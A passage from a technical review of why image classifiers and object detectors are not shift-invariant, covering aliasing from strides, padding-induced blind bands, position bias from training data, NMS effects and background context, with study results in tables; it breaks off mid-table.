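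Azulay and Weiss prove a general version of this. Applying convolutions and nonlinear steps after a stride gives the same result as applying similar steps at full resolution, with more widely spaced filters, and then taking the stride. These later steps can therefore create high frequencies that cause aliasing, even if the map was perfectly smooth when the network sampled it. This means blurring can't guarantee invariance, though it can still reduce the failures. The size of the effect depends on the learned numbers. With a threshold of 1 instead of 5, the sums in the example would be 6 and 5.

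A ReLU is harmless in a network without strides because moving the image by one pixel moves the feature map by one whole position, and a ReLU handles whole-position shifts perfectly. Strides create fractional shifts, which a ReLU does not handle perfectly. After one stride of 2, a one-pixel shift in the image moves the map by half a position, and after five such strides by 1/32 of a position. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) supports this with measurements on hundreds of trained models and traces many violations of equivariance to aliasing in nonlinear steps.

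### Why training does not solve the problem

Random crops make a photograph and a copy shifted by one pixel equally likely to appear in training, so a network could in principle learn smooth filters.

The design of some layers prevents them from learning to blur. Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks*, point out that a filter must be at least two positions wide to blur anything. ResNet, the most common family of backbones, has shortcuts that carry a map past several layers. Some of these shortcuts combine a stride with a filter only one position wide, which scales all frequencies equally. Earlier layers could do the blurring instead, but only by discarding detail that other parts of the network may need. ResNet's first layer, by contrast, has filters seven positions wide, which is easily wide enough to learn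 a blur.

Azulay and Weiss also propose that training rewards a network for being invariant only on the training images. To test this, they took 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the networks had not trained on and measured how closely each one resembled its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label for photographs with the closest matches, but changed it nearly 30 per cent of the time for those with the poorest. This is a correlation, and unusual photographs may simply be harder to classify. A network's confidence also predicted how stable other networks would be, but less well than similarity to the training images did. The two explanations are compatible, since strides and nonlinear steps make the failures possible and training suppresses them mainly for familiar kinds of picture.

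### Normalization layers

Most networks also rescale their maps between layers to make training easier. A normalization layer subtracts a mean, divides by a standard deviation, and then usually multiplies by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. Scanvic, Barthélemy and Tachella (2025), in *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks*, prove two theorems about when this preserves equivariance:

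- The layer is equivariant to shifts by whole positions if and only if its learned weights and constants don't vary with position.
- It is also equivariant to shifts by fractions of a position if and only if, in addition, it computes the standard deviation over all positions of the map.

The first theorem holds because, if each position has its own weight, shifting a pattern changes the weights applied to it. The second follows from aliasing. Dividing each position by its own standard deviation multiplies two varying signals, which creates higher frequencies, much as a ReLU does. Subtracting the mean causes neither problem.

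The researchers tested this on maps from ResNet-18, using the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They compared shifting before the layer with shifting after it, on a scale where 0 means that the results point in exactly the same direction:

| Layer | Standard deviation over | Learned weights vary with position | Error, whole positions | Error, fractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | images and positions | no | 0.000000009 | 0.000001 |
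| Layer normalization in ConvNeXt | channels at one position | no | 0.000000005 | 0.002 |
| Layer normalization of the whole map | channels and positions | yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The ordering matches the theorems exactly, but the errors of 0.5 partly reflect the random weights that Scanvic and colleagues used to imitate learned ones. A trained network might do better or worse.

Batch normalization, which ResNet uses, is therefore not a cause of the failures. ConvNeXt's normalization can contribute to them even when the image moves by a whole pixel, because that shift becomes a fraction of a position after the first stride. But an error of 0.002 in one layer is small, and the study didn't measure whether it changes any labels.

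### Patches in vision transformers

A vision transformer turns each patch of the image into a list of numbers, called a token. *Alias-Free ViT* points out that this step is a convolution whose filter width and stride both equal the patch width. With patches 16 pixels wide, the first step applies the full stride of 16, and only 1 in 256 shifts moves the content intact from one set of patches to another. Suppose a letter occupies columns 3 to 12 of a patch whose columns run from 0 to 15. After a shift of four pixels to the right, it occupies columns 7 to 16, so its last column falls in the next patch.

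Even a shift of exactly 16 pixels can change the output, because many vision transformers add a code for each token's absolute position. With smaller shifts, nonlinear steps also affect the output, including layer normalization applied to each token separately, as in ConvNeXt. Blurring the image enough for a stride of 16 would remove every pattern that repeats more often than once every 32 pixels, and with them most of the useful detail. When the researchers redesigned these components instead, the share of labels that changed after a random whole-pixel shift fell from 16.3 to 0.8 per cent in the smaller of their two models, which is good evidence that the components were responsible.

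*Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* tries to isolate the effect of the patch borders. The study ran a trained model on the same image with the patch grid in four positions, realigned the outputs and averaged them. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in which the model must label every pixel, the average overlap with the correct regions rose from 52.90 to 53.53 per cent. Averaging over four ordinary shifts instead raised it to 53.22 per cent, so about half of the gain came from averaging itself. The remaining gain of about 0.3 percentage points is small, and the study didn't test object detectors.

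Patches don't always make transformers less stable than convolutional networks. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* found that transformers can be more equivariant than convolutional networks after training, and that larger and more accurate models of every type tend to be more equivariant. *Alias-Free ViT*, however, found that a plain vision transformer lost more accuracy than the other models tested when the researchers chose the worst crop within six pixels. The size of the movement may explain the difference. A Lie derivative measures the response to an extremely small movement, and the plain transformer also did comparatively well in *Alias-Free ViT* when the image moved by at most one pixel, mostly by fractions of a pixel. Such a small movement hardly changes what is in each patch, while a shift of several pixels can move a whole detail into another patch.

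### When only one object moves

Azulay and Weiss extend their proof to images in which different regions move by different amounts, such as when one object moves within a scene. The average over the map is still invariant if the map is shiftable and each feature's receptive field stays inside a single region. The second condition nearly always fails in a deep network, because many receptive fields contain part of the moved object and part of the scene behind it. Their contents change in a way that no shift can reproduce.

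Receptive fields grow quickly with depth. If every layer has filters three positions wide and a stride of 2, the receptive field is 3 pixels wide after one layer, then 7, 15, 31 and 63 after the next four. After five layers, a feature at the centre of a 40-pixel-wide cup would therefore cover at least 11 pixels beyond each side of the cup. Those pixels can affect the feature, but the effect may be small.

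Faster R-CNN adds a second source of mixing because it keeps only each filter's strongest response in each part of an object's rectangle. Suppose one part contains responses of 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 from a cat and 0.9 from a sofa. The detector keeps the 0.9, so the cat contributes nothing to that value. Averaging would have diluted the sofa's response with the cat's.

Experiments confirm that mixing can change a label. In a test by Rosenfeld and colleagues, YOLOv3 changed a cat's label to "zebra". YOLOv3 based its classification on a single cell of its feature map and did not pool features over a rectangle, so the other pixels must have affected the label through that cell's receptive field. The wider claim that this kind of interference causes most transplant failures is still a conjecture.

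Moving an object also changes its alignment with the stride. Rosenfeld and colleagues moved objects in steps of 10 pixels, so with a stride of 16 an object returns to the same alignment only every 80 pixels. Some of the changes that they attribute to new neighbours may instead have come from the alignment, at least for the transplanted object. Alignment can't explain changes in the detection of a distant cup, because the cup didn't move.

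### How attention links distant objects

Transformer detectors can combine information from opposite sides of an image in a single layer. From the features at each position, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. It compares one position's query with the keys of all positions, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values. For all positions together, this is

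softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V,

where Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a query. The softmax step replaces each score a with eᵃ and divides by the total.

Suppose the query at a cup gives scores of 2 for the cup, 1 for the table and 0 for a distant patch of wall. The weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Pasting an elephant with a score of 2 over the wall changes the weights to 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. The cup's weight falls by more than a third, although none of its pixels has changed.

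Attention lets a neighbouring object affect the features used to detect another object, but this does not mean it often causes errors. A transformer adds the result of attention to the original features, so an object's own features are retained, and training can teach the network to give irrelevant objects low attention scores. Some newer detectors also restrict attention. RF-DETR uses deformable attention, in which each query combines values from only a few selected points. Its backbone is still a transformer, however, so distant regions can influence each other there.

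*Butterfly Effect Attack* (2022) gives direct evidence of long-range effects. The study searched for changes to the right-hand side of an image that would alter detections on the left, where every pixel stayed the same. The changes it found resized boxes, made the detector find an object it had missed, and made it detect a person who wasn't there. On one image, DETR's output changed while a YOLO detector's stayed the same, even when the alterations were visible to a person. That fits the idea that attention makes distant effects easier, but a single image is weak evidence for a difference between the designs. Because the study searched for damaging changes, it also doesn't show how often an ordinary object would have such an effect.

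### A chain reaction in non-maximum suppression

Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that non-maximum suppression (NMS), which deletes a box if it overlaps too much with a higher-scoring one, may also spread the effect of an inserted object. Suppose three people stand close together in a row, and the detector deletes a box when this overlap is above 0.5. Their boxes, A, B and C, are each 100 pixels square, and each is 25 pixels to the right of the last. Neighbouring boxes have an overlap (shared area divided by combined area) of 75/125 = 0.6, while A and C have an overlap of 50/150 = 0.33. If B has the highest score, the detector keeps only B. If an inserted object lowers B's score below A's, the detector deletes B and keeps both A and C.

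Someone now pastes an elephant over the left edge of A, which lowers A's score from 0.9 to 0.5:

| Box | Score before | Result before | Score after | Result after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | kept | 0.50 | deleted because of B |
| B | 0.60 | deleted because of A | 0.60 | kept |
| C | 0.55 | kept | 0.55 | deleted because of B |

B appears and C disappears, although the elephant touches neither and their scores are unchanged. This is arithmetically possible, but Rosenfeld and colleagues offer this mechanism only as a partial explanation of their results and don't report tracing any failure to it.

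The chain can't easily extend across a room. Two boxes of equal size overlap by more than 0.5 only if one is shifted sideways from the other by less than a third of their width. A chain of 100-pixel boxes would therefore need at least twelve links to cover 400 pixels, with suitable scores all along the way. Crowds and full bookshelves might provide such a chain, but a lone cup across an empty floor would not.

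Detectors also often apply NMS to each class separately. PyTorch's *batched_nms* never removes a box because it overlaps a box of another class, and Roboflow's *prediction parameters* guide describes suppression across classes as an option that is off by default. A box labelled "elephant" then can't suppress one labelled "cup", so A, B and C must all have the same label. A changed label can still start a chain, because a couch box relabelled as a chair no longer suppresses other couch boxes. Separate treatment also allows one object to keep two boxes with different labels, like the hot dog that was labelled both a sandwich and a doughnut.

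This limit is weaker for Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, which made up four of the five detectors in the elephant study. Their first stage applies NMS to proposals that don't have class names yet, so a proposal for the elephant can delete one for a chair if the two overlap strongly. Proposals for the inserted object may also fill places on the limited list that goes to the second stage, pushing out weaker proposals far away. The object could then affect distant detections, but this is speculation until someone checks which proposals disappear.

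Detectors without NMS can't have this kind of chain reaction. They include DETR and its successors Deformable DETR, RT-DETR, D-FINE and DEIM. Roboflow, which develops RF-DETR, says its model doesn't need NMS either. Among the YOLO models, YOLOv10 introduced a version without NMS, but YOLOv8 and YOLO11 use it, and so does the later YOLOv13, according to *YOLO26* (2025).

In June 2026, Jocher and colleagues presented YOLO26's branch without NMS as the normal one. According to Ultralytics' current guide, however, prediction uses NMS unless the user turns it off. Ultralytics gives accuracy as the reason in *New Release*, its announcement of software version 8.4.142. The branch with NMS scores 0.6 to 0.8 points higher in average precision, for example 57.5 against 56.9 for the largest model.

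*Butterfly Effect Attack* shows that long-range effects also occur in DETR, which doesn't use NMS. YOLO26 would allow a cleaner test, because it has one branch with NMS and one without, and both share a backbone. One could move an elephant through a scene and compare the two outputs. If distant objects disappeared only from the branch with NMS, and their scores before NMS hadn't changed, NMS would be the cause. If the scores had already fallen, the cause would have to be in the features.

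## Where in the frame the object stands

Object detectors are less accurate near the edges of an image than in the middle. The two main explanations are padding and the training data. Padding, the artificial values that a network adds around its feature maps, can distort the features near the edge. Photographers usually put their subjects in the middle, so training images contain fewer objects near the edge, and those objects may also look different.

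In *Zone Evaluation*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues measured how large the difference is. They divided each COCO validation image into a small central rectangle and four rings around it, then calculated average precision (AP) for each zone, counting only the objects and detections whose centres lay in it. The column headings give each zone's share of the image area:

| Detector | Overall AP | Outermost ring (36%) | 28% | 20% | 12% | Central rectangle (4%) |
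|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 40.1 | 29.8 | 36.2 | 39.8 | 39.1 | 45.7 |
| GFocal | 40.1 | 31.1 | 37.5 | 39.4 | 38.5 | 43.8 |
| YOLOv5-m | 45.2 | 36.0 | 42.3 | 44.5 | 43.2 | 46.7 |
| Deformable DETR | 46.1 | 36.3 | 42.6 | 45.6 | 45.1 | 51.2 |

All 13 models in the COCO test scored lowest in the outermost ring and highest in the central rectangle, with a gap of 10.7 to 15.9 points. DETR and GFocal, a one-stage detector, have the same overall AP, but GFocal does better near the edge and DETR in the middle. This difference might matter to someone choosing a detector for a fixed security camera.

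The way the zones are scored can't explain the gap. If an object's centre lies just inside a zone and the centre of its detected box lies just outside, the evaluation counts a miss in one zone and a false detection in the next. This lowers the zone scores a little, but it should affect the outermost ring less than the middle rings, because the outermost ring borders only one other zone and each middle ring borders two. Object size doesn't explain the gap either. Large objects are more common in the middle, but when Zheng and colleagues compared only objects of similar size, the central rectangle's score was still more than 10 points higher.

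### A blind band in a traffic-light detector

The clearest example of a failure due to padding comes from a driving video. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) studied a detector that gave a high score to a small but clearly visible traffic light in one frame and missed it completely in the next. The car had moved forward, so the main difference between the frames was a small vertical shift. The detector was a version of SSD, the light one-stage design also used in the elephant study.

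The researchers averaged the network's feature maps over the test images and saw straight lines near the edges that matched nothing in the scenes. To remove the scenes, they gave the network an all-zero image. The first layer's average map was uniform, and the second layer's was uniform except for a border one position wide. The border thickened in later layers, and by the eighth the lines were spreading inwards.

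Zero padding causes these lines. A layer adds a learned constant to its output, so its map of an all-zero image can be nonzero. The next layer surrounds this map with zeros, which creates an edge where the image has none. Filters in later layers respond to this false edge and spread its effect further into the map.

In the maps that SSD uses to find small objects, the lines formed a band near the top. Inside the band, the score for "background" was higher than elsewhere and the score for "traffic light" was lower. A clearly visible traffic light in the band received a score of only 7 per cent, far below the cut-off. When the researchers shifted the whole image up or down far enough to move the light out of the band, the score became high again. They also tested images with a single traffic light at different positions, and the detector failed exactly where the band was.

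They then switched the trained network to mirror padding, which fills the extra positions with copies of the values just inside the edge. The traffic light's score became nearly constant across the image, though it still rose and fell slightly with the spacing of the anchors, and the light remained difficult to detect at the right and bottom edges. Because they used the same traffic light and did not retrain the network, this is strong evidence that zero padding caused the blind band.

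The score of 7 per cent comes from one traffic light in one scene, but the problem seems to have affected many others. When the researchers retrained the detector with mirror padding, its AP50 rose from 49.6 to 57.0. At the stricter overlap threshold of 0.75, AP more than doubled, from 3.7 to 8.4, which fits their finding that the lines also disturbed the positions of the boxes.

### Why 225 pixels can be better than 224

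The right and bottom edges remained difficult because the network padded its maps unevenly. For example, a row of four values with a zero added at each end becomes 0 a b c d 0. A filter three positions wide with a stride of 2 covers (0 a b) and then (b c d), so it uses the left zero but never reaches the right one. With five values, it also covers (d e 0) and uses both zeros.

To pad evenly, the filter must finish exactly at the end of the padded row. For an input of width W, this layer would then have (W + 1)/2 outputs, which is a whole number only if W is odd. Many backbones, including the ResNet family, have five such layers in a row. For all five to pad evenly, the image width must be

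W = 32a + 1,

where a is a whole number. A width of 225 works, because 225 = 32 × 7 + 1, and the maps are then 113, 57, 29, 15 and 8 positions wide. The standard ImageNet width of 224 fails at every one of the five layers. The filters then see padding zeros at the left and top of the map but never at the right and bottom, and in the ResNets that Alsallakh and colleagues examined, some of the average filters had become visibly lopsided.

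Retraining with images of 225 × 225 pixels largely removed the lopsidedness. The researchers filled the extra row and column with constant values, so the network received no additional information about the scene. Accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points in the five classifiers they tested, for example from 75.65 to 76.01 per cent in ResNet-50. These gains are small, but they require almost no extra computation. The right image size depends on the network, however. VGG shrinks its maps with pooling windows two positions wide and no padding, so the image size should be a multiple of 32, such as 224.

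### How a network can tell where an object is

Padding can do more than create a few bad positions. It can tell the network where in the image an object is, even though every filter is the same at every position. Suppose a filter simply copies the value one place to its right:

| Input | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 1 0 | 1 |

If the 1 is at the left end, its copy falls outside the map and is lost. The largest output therefore shows whether the 1 is at the left or right end, even though taking the maximum should discard all information about position. Kayhan and van Gemert demonstrated this in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) with a one-layer, single-filter network that learned to distinguish perfectly between a patch at the top left of an image and the same patch at the bottom right.

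A deeper network can also detect position far from the edge, because its receptive fields are large. The researchers put small photographs in one of two corners of a black square, then surrounded the square with wider and wider black borders. ResNet-18 could still distinguish the two positions with a 128-pixel border. No point in a standard 224-pixel image is more than 112 pixels from an edge, so position information is available throughout the image.

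A network can also come to rely on position when it shouldn't. For another test, Kayhan and van Gemert trained small networks to say whether a red block was to the left or the right of a green one. In the training images, one arrangement always appeared near the top and the other near the bottom. They then tested the networks on images with the same bias and on images with the bias reversed:

| Treatment of the edge | Accuracy, same bias (%) | Accuracy, reversed bias (%) |
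|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary zero padding | 99.8 | 8.4 |
| Wrap-around padding | 73.7 | 73.7 |
| Enough zeros for every filter value to reach every pixel | 89.7 | 89.7 |

The network with ordinary zero padding had mostly learned "top or bottom" instead of "left or right". The network with no padding did worst when the bias was reversed, so the zeros can't be the only cause. Without padding, part of each filter never reaches the outermost pixels, and the network can use this to work out position. Wider zero padding lets the whole filter reach them, but it enlarges the feature maps and made ResNet-50 about 15 per cent slower to train.

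In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) tested whether networks trained only to classify photographs also encode position. They froze the networks and trained one extra layer to turn their features into a map that grows steadily brighter from left to right, which is possible only if the features contain information about position. The output's correlation with the correct map was 0.93 for ResNet-152 and 0.74 for VGG16, but only 0.01 when the extra layer worked directly from the pixels. With an all-black image, which has no objects or scenery that could indicate position, the correlation for ResNet-152 was 0.99.

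When Islam and colleagues removed the zero padding from VGG16, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.38. VGG16 had already learned to use the padding, whereas Kayhan and van Gemert trained their network without padding from the start, so it could learn to use another clue. This difference could explain why the two results seem to contradict each other. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), a follow-up to the study by Islam and colleagues, found that zero padding provides more information about position than other common kinds of padding.

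A network may contain information about position that affects few of its results. In *Padding Aware Neurons*, Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023) found that roughly 2 per cent of the filters in three classifiers respond distinctively to the padded edge. They switched the 81 such filters in ResNet-50 from zero padding to a form of mirror padding. The average probability of some classes changed by more than 7 per cent, but only 67 of the 5,000 photographs whose outputs changed most received a different label. In ordinary classification, then, padding seems to change the scores much more often than the label.

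### What photographers teach a network

The other explanation is that people tend to centre their subjects when they take photographs. When Azulay and Weiss marked the eyes of the dogs in ImageNet's "Tibetan terrier" class, they found that almost every picture was a centred close-up of the face. A network can learn to classify such pictures without learning much about small terriers near the edge. Detection data have a similar bias. *Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection* (2026) shows that objects cluster towards the middle in COCO, in the indoor scenes of SUN RGB-D and even in the drone images of VisDrone.

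This bias matters because Azulay and Weiss found that a one-pixel shift changes the label far more often for unusual photographs than for those that closely resemble the training images. To vary familiarity more directly, they repeated their black-frame test with photographs of different sizes. A one-pixel shift changed the label about 10 per cent of the time when the photograph nearly filled the 224-pixel input, and about 30 per cent of the time for the more modern networks when it was the original 100 pixels. The strides and padding didn't change, so they can't explain the difference by themselves. However, shrinking a photograph also removes detail that would help the network recognise it.

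Azulay and Weiss tested whether training on more varied positions and sizes makes a network more stable. They trained one network on the original CIFAR-10 images, one on images shrunk and moved around on a black background, and one on images enlarged and cropped. Training on altered images improved stability mainly for test images altered in the same way. The network trained on shrunken images did not learn to ignore position in general.

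Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, tested newer classifiers with the same object in the centre of an image and in the top right corner. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, filled the holes, and pasted the objects back at three sizes. They then fine-tuned ResNet-50 on equal numbers of images of every kind in their dataset. These are its accuracies, in per cent, with each object on its own original background:

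| Object width (pixels, in a 224-pixel image) | Centre, before | Corner, before | Centre, after | Corner, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 45.8 | 36.7 | 62.3 | 60.8 |
| 84 | 62.2 | 56.8 | 73.4 | 72.6 |
| 112 | 72.4 | 70.2 | 77.2 | 77.1 |

Before the extra training, moving a small object from the centre to the corner lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points. Size had a much larger effect: doubling the width of a centred object from 56 to 112 pixels raised accuracy by almost 27 points. After the extra training, accuracy was at most 1.5 points lower in the corner than in the centre. The network's design, including its padding, hadn't changed, so padding doesn't necessarily make a classifier do badly in the corner.

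The type of training matters, though. A different ResNet-50, trained with a standard set of stronger augmentations, was more accurate in both places than one trained without them, but the gap between the two places for the smallest objects was 10.7 points instead of 6.1. Fatima and colleagues also used the same two places for fine-tuning and testing, so, given the CIFAR-10 results, their fine-tuned network may not do equally well with an object elsewhere, such as at the lower left.

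### Moving border objects to the middle

Zheng and colleagues tested whether moving objects to the middle of an image makes them easier to detect, using 14,976 objects from the PASCAL VOC test images. They cut the objects out, scaled them to the same size and arranged them in a 3 × 3 grid on black images 600 pixels square. The detector GFocal did worst in the middle square. An earlier experiment by other researchers had suggested that moving objects towards the edge makes recognition worse, but it used only 100 images.

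The researchers then grouped the objects by their position in the original photographs. In all five datasets they tried, objects from the middle of a photograph were easier to detect in every square of the grid than objects from near the border. In these experiments, an object's position in the original photograph mattered more than its position in the test image.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that border objects look different from central ones in ways that people can't see. The grid test supports the claim that they look different, but some of the differences may be easy to see. The edge of a photograph often cuts off part of an object, such as half a bus, and the object is still incomplete after someone moves it to the middle. Border objects may also be blurred or partly hidden behind other objects. The researchers mention both possibilities but couldn't measure them because the datasets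 don't label them.

They also compared the detector's internal features for the two groups. Central objects in the test images had features closer to those of central objects in the training images, and border objects were closer to other border objects. This is weaker evidence than the grid test because the researchers took the features from a map of the whole photograph, and Kayhan and van Gemert point out that such features can include information about position. The two groups might therefore differ partly because of padding, even if the objects looked alike.

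The grid is also too coarse to reveal a narrow blind band at the edge. An object in the middle of an outer square would be centred 100 pixels from the edge, or a sixth of the image's width, whereas the outermost ring in the COCO test is only a tenth of the width. The grid test is therefore good evidence against a general advantage for the middle of the frame, but it provides little evidence about objects right at the edge.

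### Giving border objects more weight in training

If border objects do badly because the detector has learned too little from them, it should help to increase their influence on training. A detector that uses anchors learns to find an object from the anchors that overlap it by at least some threshold t. Zheng and colleagues lowered this threshold towards the edge, so that border objects would have more anchors to learn from. An anchor centred at (x, y) now counts if its overlap is at least

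t − γα(x, y), where α(x, y) = 2 max(|x − W/2|/W, |y − H/2|/H).

Here W and H are the image's width and height, and γ sets the strength of the adjustment. The value of α is 0 at the centre of the image and 1 at the edge. With t = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, an anchor needs an overlap of 0.5 at the centre, 0.4 halfway to the edge and 0.3 at the edge. These are the results for GFocal, trained and tested separately on each dataset:

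| Dataset | Outermost ring, before → after | Central rectangle, before → after | Overall AP, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 34.3 → 37.6 | 56.1 → 55.4 | 52.2 → 52.8 |
| COCO | 31.1 → 31.2 | 43.8 → 42.9 | 40.1 → 40.3 |
| Face masks | 60.4 → 60.6 | 70.9 → 69.8 | 71.3 → 71.6 |
| Fruit | 60.8 → 65.7 | 83.8 → 82.7 | 76.6 → 77.0 |

The method clearly improved detection of border objects on PASCAL VOC and the fruit images, but barely improved it on COCO. The gap between the middle and the border on COCO shrank by 1.0 point, but 0.9 of that came from a lower score in the middle. Zheng and colleagues emphasise that the variance between zones on COCO fell from 16.9 to 14.4, but lower variance is a poor measure of success if the main change is a lower score in the best zone.

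A related version gives errors near the edge more weight in training, without changing which anchors count. It helped GFocal about as much, raising its score in the outermost ring on PASCAL VOC to 37.1. The score there for DINO, a successor to DETR, rose only from 47.1 to 47.4. The researchers suggest that DINO gained little because DETR-family detectors match each object to a single prediction, which leaves few training examples to rebalance.

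They also reversed the adjustment by reducing the number of anchors that counted in the middle of the image, and the detector became better near the edge than in the middle. This shows that the amount of training in each zone can change which zone does best. However, the modest results of the remedy suggest that too little training didn't cause all of the original gap.

### How the two explanations fit together

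Padding is a poor explanation for most of the gap between zones. If it put every border object at a disadvantage, the gap should be similar in every dataset. But on pictures of safety helmets, GFocal scored 45.9 in the outermost ring and 47.8 in the central rectangle, a gap of only 1.9 points. Its score on those pictures still varied from 36.6 to 52.8 across five horizontal strips, so position affected the score in a way that distance from the edge did not explain.

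Zheng and colleagues also gave GFocal the wider zero padding that Kayhan and van Gemert recommend. On COCO, the gap between the outermost ring and the central rectangle fell from 12.7 to 10.8 points, but scores fell in all five zones and overall AP dropped from 40.1 to 38.6. They changed the padding only in the detector's final layers, so the backbone's padding could still have contributed to the gap.

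The training data can't explain the missed traffic light, though. Its pixels were the same inside and outside the band, and the detector found it as soon as the image moved. Such a failure would barely change the zone scores. Suppose a blind band covers 3 per cent of the frame, objects are spread evenly, and the detector misses everything in the band. The share of objects it finds would fall by at most 3 percentage points, but the detector would be useless to anyone who needed it to find a traffic light in that band.

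Both explanations can be right, because the zone scores are averages over thousands of objects, while the blind band is a failure at particular positions in one detector. They can also work together. In the test with red and green blocks, the treatment of the edge gave the network information about position, and the biased training images trained it to rely on that information.

Grounding DINO's misses clustered in different places in different street scenes. Neither padding nor a general weakness near the edge fully explains this, because either one should produce misses in roughly the same place in every scene.

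### Evidence from newer models

The zone scores come from detectors published in 2023 or earlier, and comparable scores for newer models such as YOLO26 and RF-DETR don't seem to be available. Work from 2025 and 2026 on other kinds of model suggests that the underlying problems persist.

*AdaSpot* (2026) describes a system that finds the exact moment of events in sports videos. It first makes a rough map of where the action is, then examines one region of each frame at high resolution. With zero padding, the map was weaker near the edges, so the system tended to avoid regions there even when they contained the ball. This is much the same failure as the missed traffic light, which was published six years earlier. Padding with copies of the outermost values instead of zeros gave better results.

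Vision transformers also encode position, partly because designers build it in. *What DINO saw* (2026) trained a simple readout to recover each patch's coordinates from DINOv2's features for one microscope image. The readout still worked to a significant degree on a different microscope image, so it must have relied on something other than the first image's content. Replacing the usual position code with one based on the distances between patches reduced this effect.

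In models that answer questions about images, position bias may not come from the visual part at all. *Beyond the Vision Encoder* (2025) moved a key picture around within a larger composite image and found that the answers varied with its position. The researchers then covered 400 small regions of the composite one at a time to see which ones affected the answer. The important regions moved with the key picture, and they concluded that the models detected it equally well everywhere and that the bias arose later, in interpreting the visual information.

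Removing information about position isn't always desirable. Kayhan and van Gemert note that sofas tend to be low in a photograph and the sky tends to be high, and a network should use such clues when they are reliable. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) found that transformers did better without a learned code for absolute position on data where position was a weak clue to the class, but models that learned more about position did better where the clue was stronger. A detector for a fixed camera above a motorway could reasonably learn where the lanes are, but that knowledge would hurt its performance if someone moved the camera.

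## Replacing the background

A network can use an object's surroundings, like its position in the frame, as a clue to what the object is. A white speck on a lake is more likely to be a boat than a sheep. Replacing the background tests how much a model depends on such clues. People rely on surroundings too, so researchers can judge a detector's mistakes by comparing them with people's mistakes.

### How people cope with the wrong setting

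For *Scene Perception* (1982), Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz made 247 pictures by laying transparent sheets with drawn objects over drawn scenes, such as a kitchen or a street. In most of them, an object was wrong in at least one of five ways: it floated in the air, was unlikely in that scene, stood in an unlikely place (one fire hydrant was on top of a mailbox), was the wrong size, or let the background show through it.

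Each of 96 students read the name of an object, saw a scene for 150 milliseconds, then saw a dot marking one place in it and said whether the named object had been there. The students missed 45.0 per cent of the objects that broke a rule and 24.9 per cent of those that didn't. Their wrong "yes" answers also became slightly more common, so they weren't simply answering "no" when something looked odd. When the researchers compared the same object breaking a rule and not breaking one, and allowed for its size, camouflage and distance from the centre of gaze, the gap shrank from 20.1 to 12.6 percentage points.

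People found a hydrant in a kitchen no harder to detect than one on a mailbox in a street, so an odd position in the right scene did as much harm as the wrong scene. However, an oddly placed object did not affect the detection of other objects. For example, a sofa floating above a street did not make people miss a hydrant standing normally on the pavement. In the elephant study, a transplanted object did, in rare cases, change the detection of other objects without covering any of them.

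Bar and Ullman (1996), in *Spatial context in recognition*, likewise found that people recognise objects faster and with fewer errors when the objects in a scene are properly arranged. To see whether computer models behave similarly, Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *When Pigs Fly*, tested several on pictures that people had already seen in the experiments of *Putting visual object recognition in context* (2019). People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and typed a name for the object in a marked box. The researchers also gave Faster R-CNN the correct box, so its figures show how well it named objects, not whether it could find them. These are the percentages of correct names, with object size in degrees of visual angle (a thumb at arm's length covers about two):

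| Object size | Tested | Original photograph | Pasted on a matching background | Pasted on a wrong background | Almost no background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | People | 56.0 | 18.8 | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | Faster R-CNN | 24.9 | 10.9 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| 3.5 to 4.5 | People | 78.9 | 66.0 | 38.8 | 62.0 |
| 3.5 to 4.5 | Faster R-CNN | 65.1 | 53.2 | 39.0 | 42.9 |
| 7 to 9 | People | 88.7 | 70.7 | 59.0 | 77.4 |
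| 7 to 9 | Faster R-CNN | 71.5 | 64.3 | 55.0 | 64.6 |

Surroundings matter most for small objects. Without them, people's accuracy fell by 46 points for the smallest objects but by only 11 for the largest. Accuracy was lower with a wrong background than with almost no background, and the difference was greater for people than for Faster R-CNN. For the largest objects, it was 18 points for people and 10 for the detector. People therefore also have trouble with objects in strange settings, at least when they get only a glimpse. With more time, they do recognise such objects, as Rosenfeld and colleagues pointed out.

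The table also shows that pasting itself lowers accuracy. People's accuracy on the largest objects fell from 88.7 to 70.7 per cent when the objects were pasted onto a matching background. A wrong background lowered it further, but by less, to 59.0 per cent. Bomatter and colleagues suggest unnatural edges and wrong relative sizes as possible reasons for the effect of pasting. An experiment that only compares original photographs with pasted ones will therefore overstate the effect of the background.

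### Image classifiers in 2020

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, controlled for the cost of pasting in their tests of image classifiers. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, and cut out the objects. Some of their test images showed only the background, with a strip of it repeated over the place where the object had been. Others showed the object on a background from a different photograph, either of the same class or of a random one. These are the accuracies, in per cent, of two copies of ResNet-50, one trained on all of ImageNet and one on the nine classes:

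| Test images | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2 | 96.3 |
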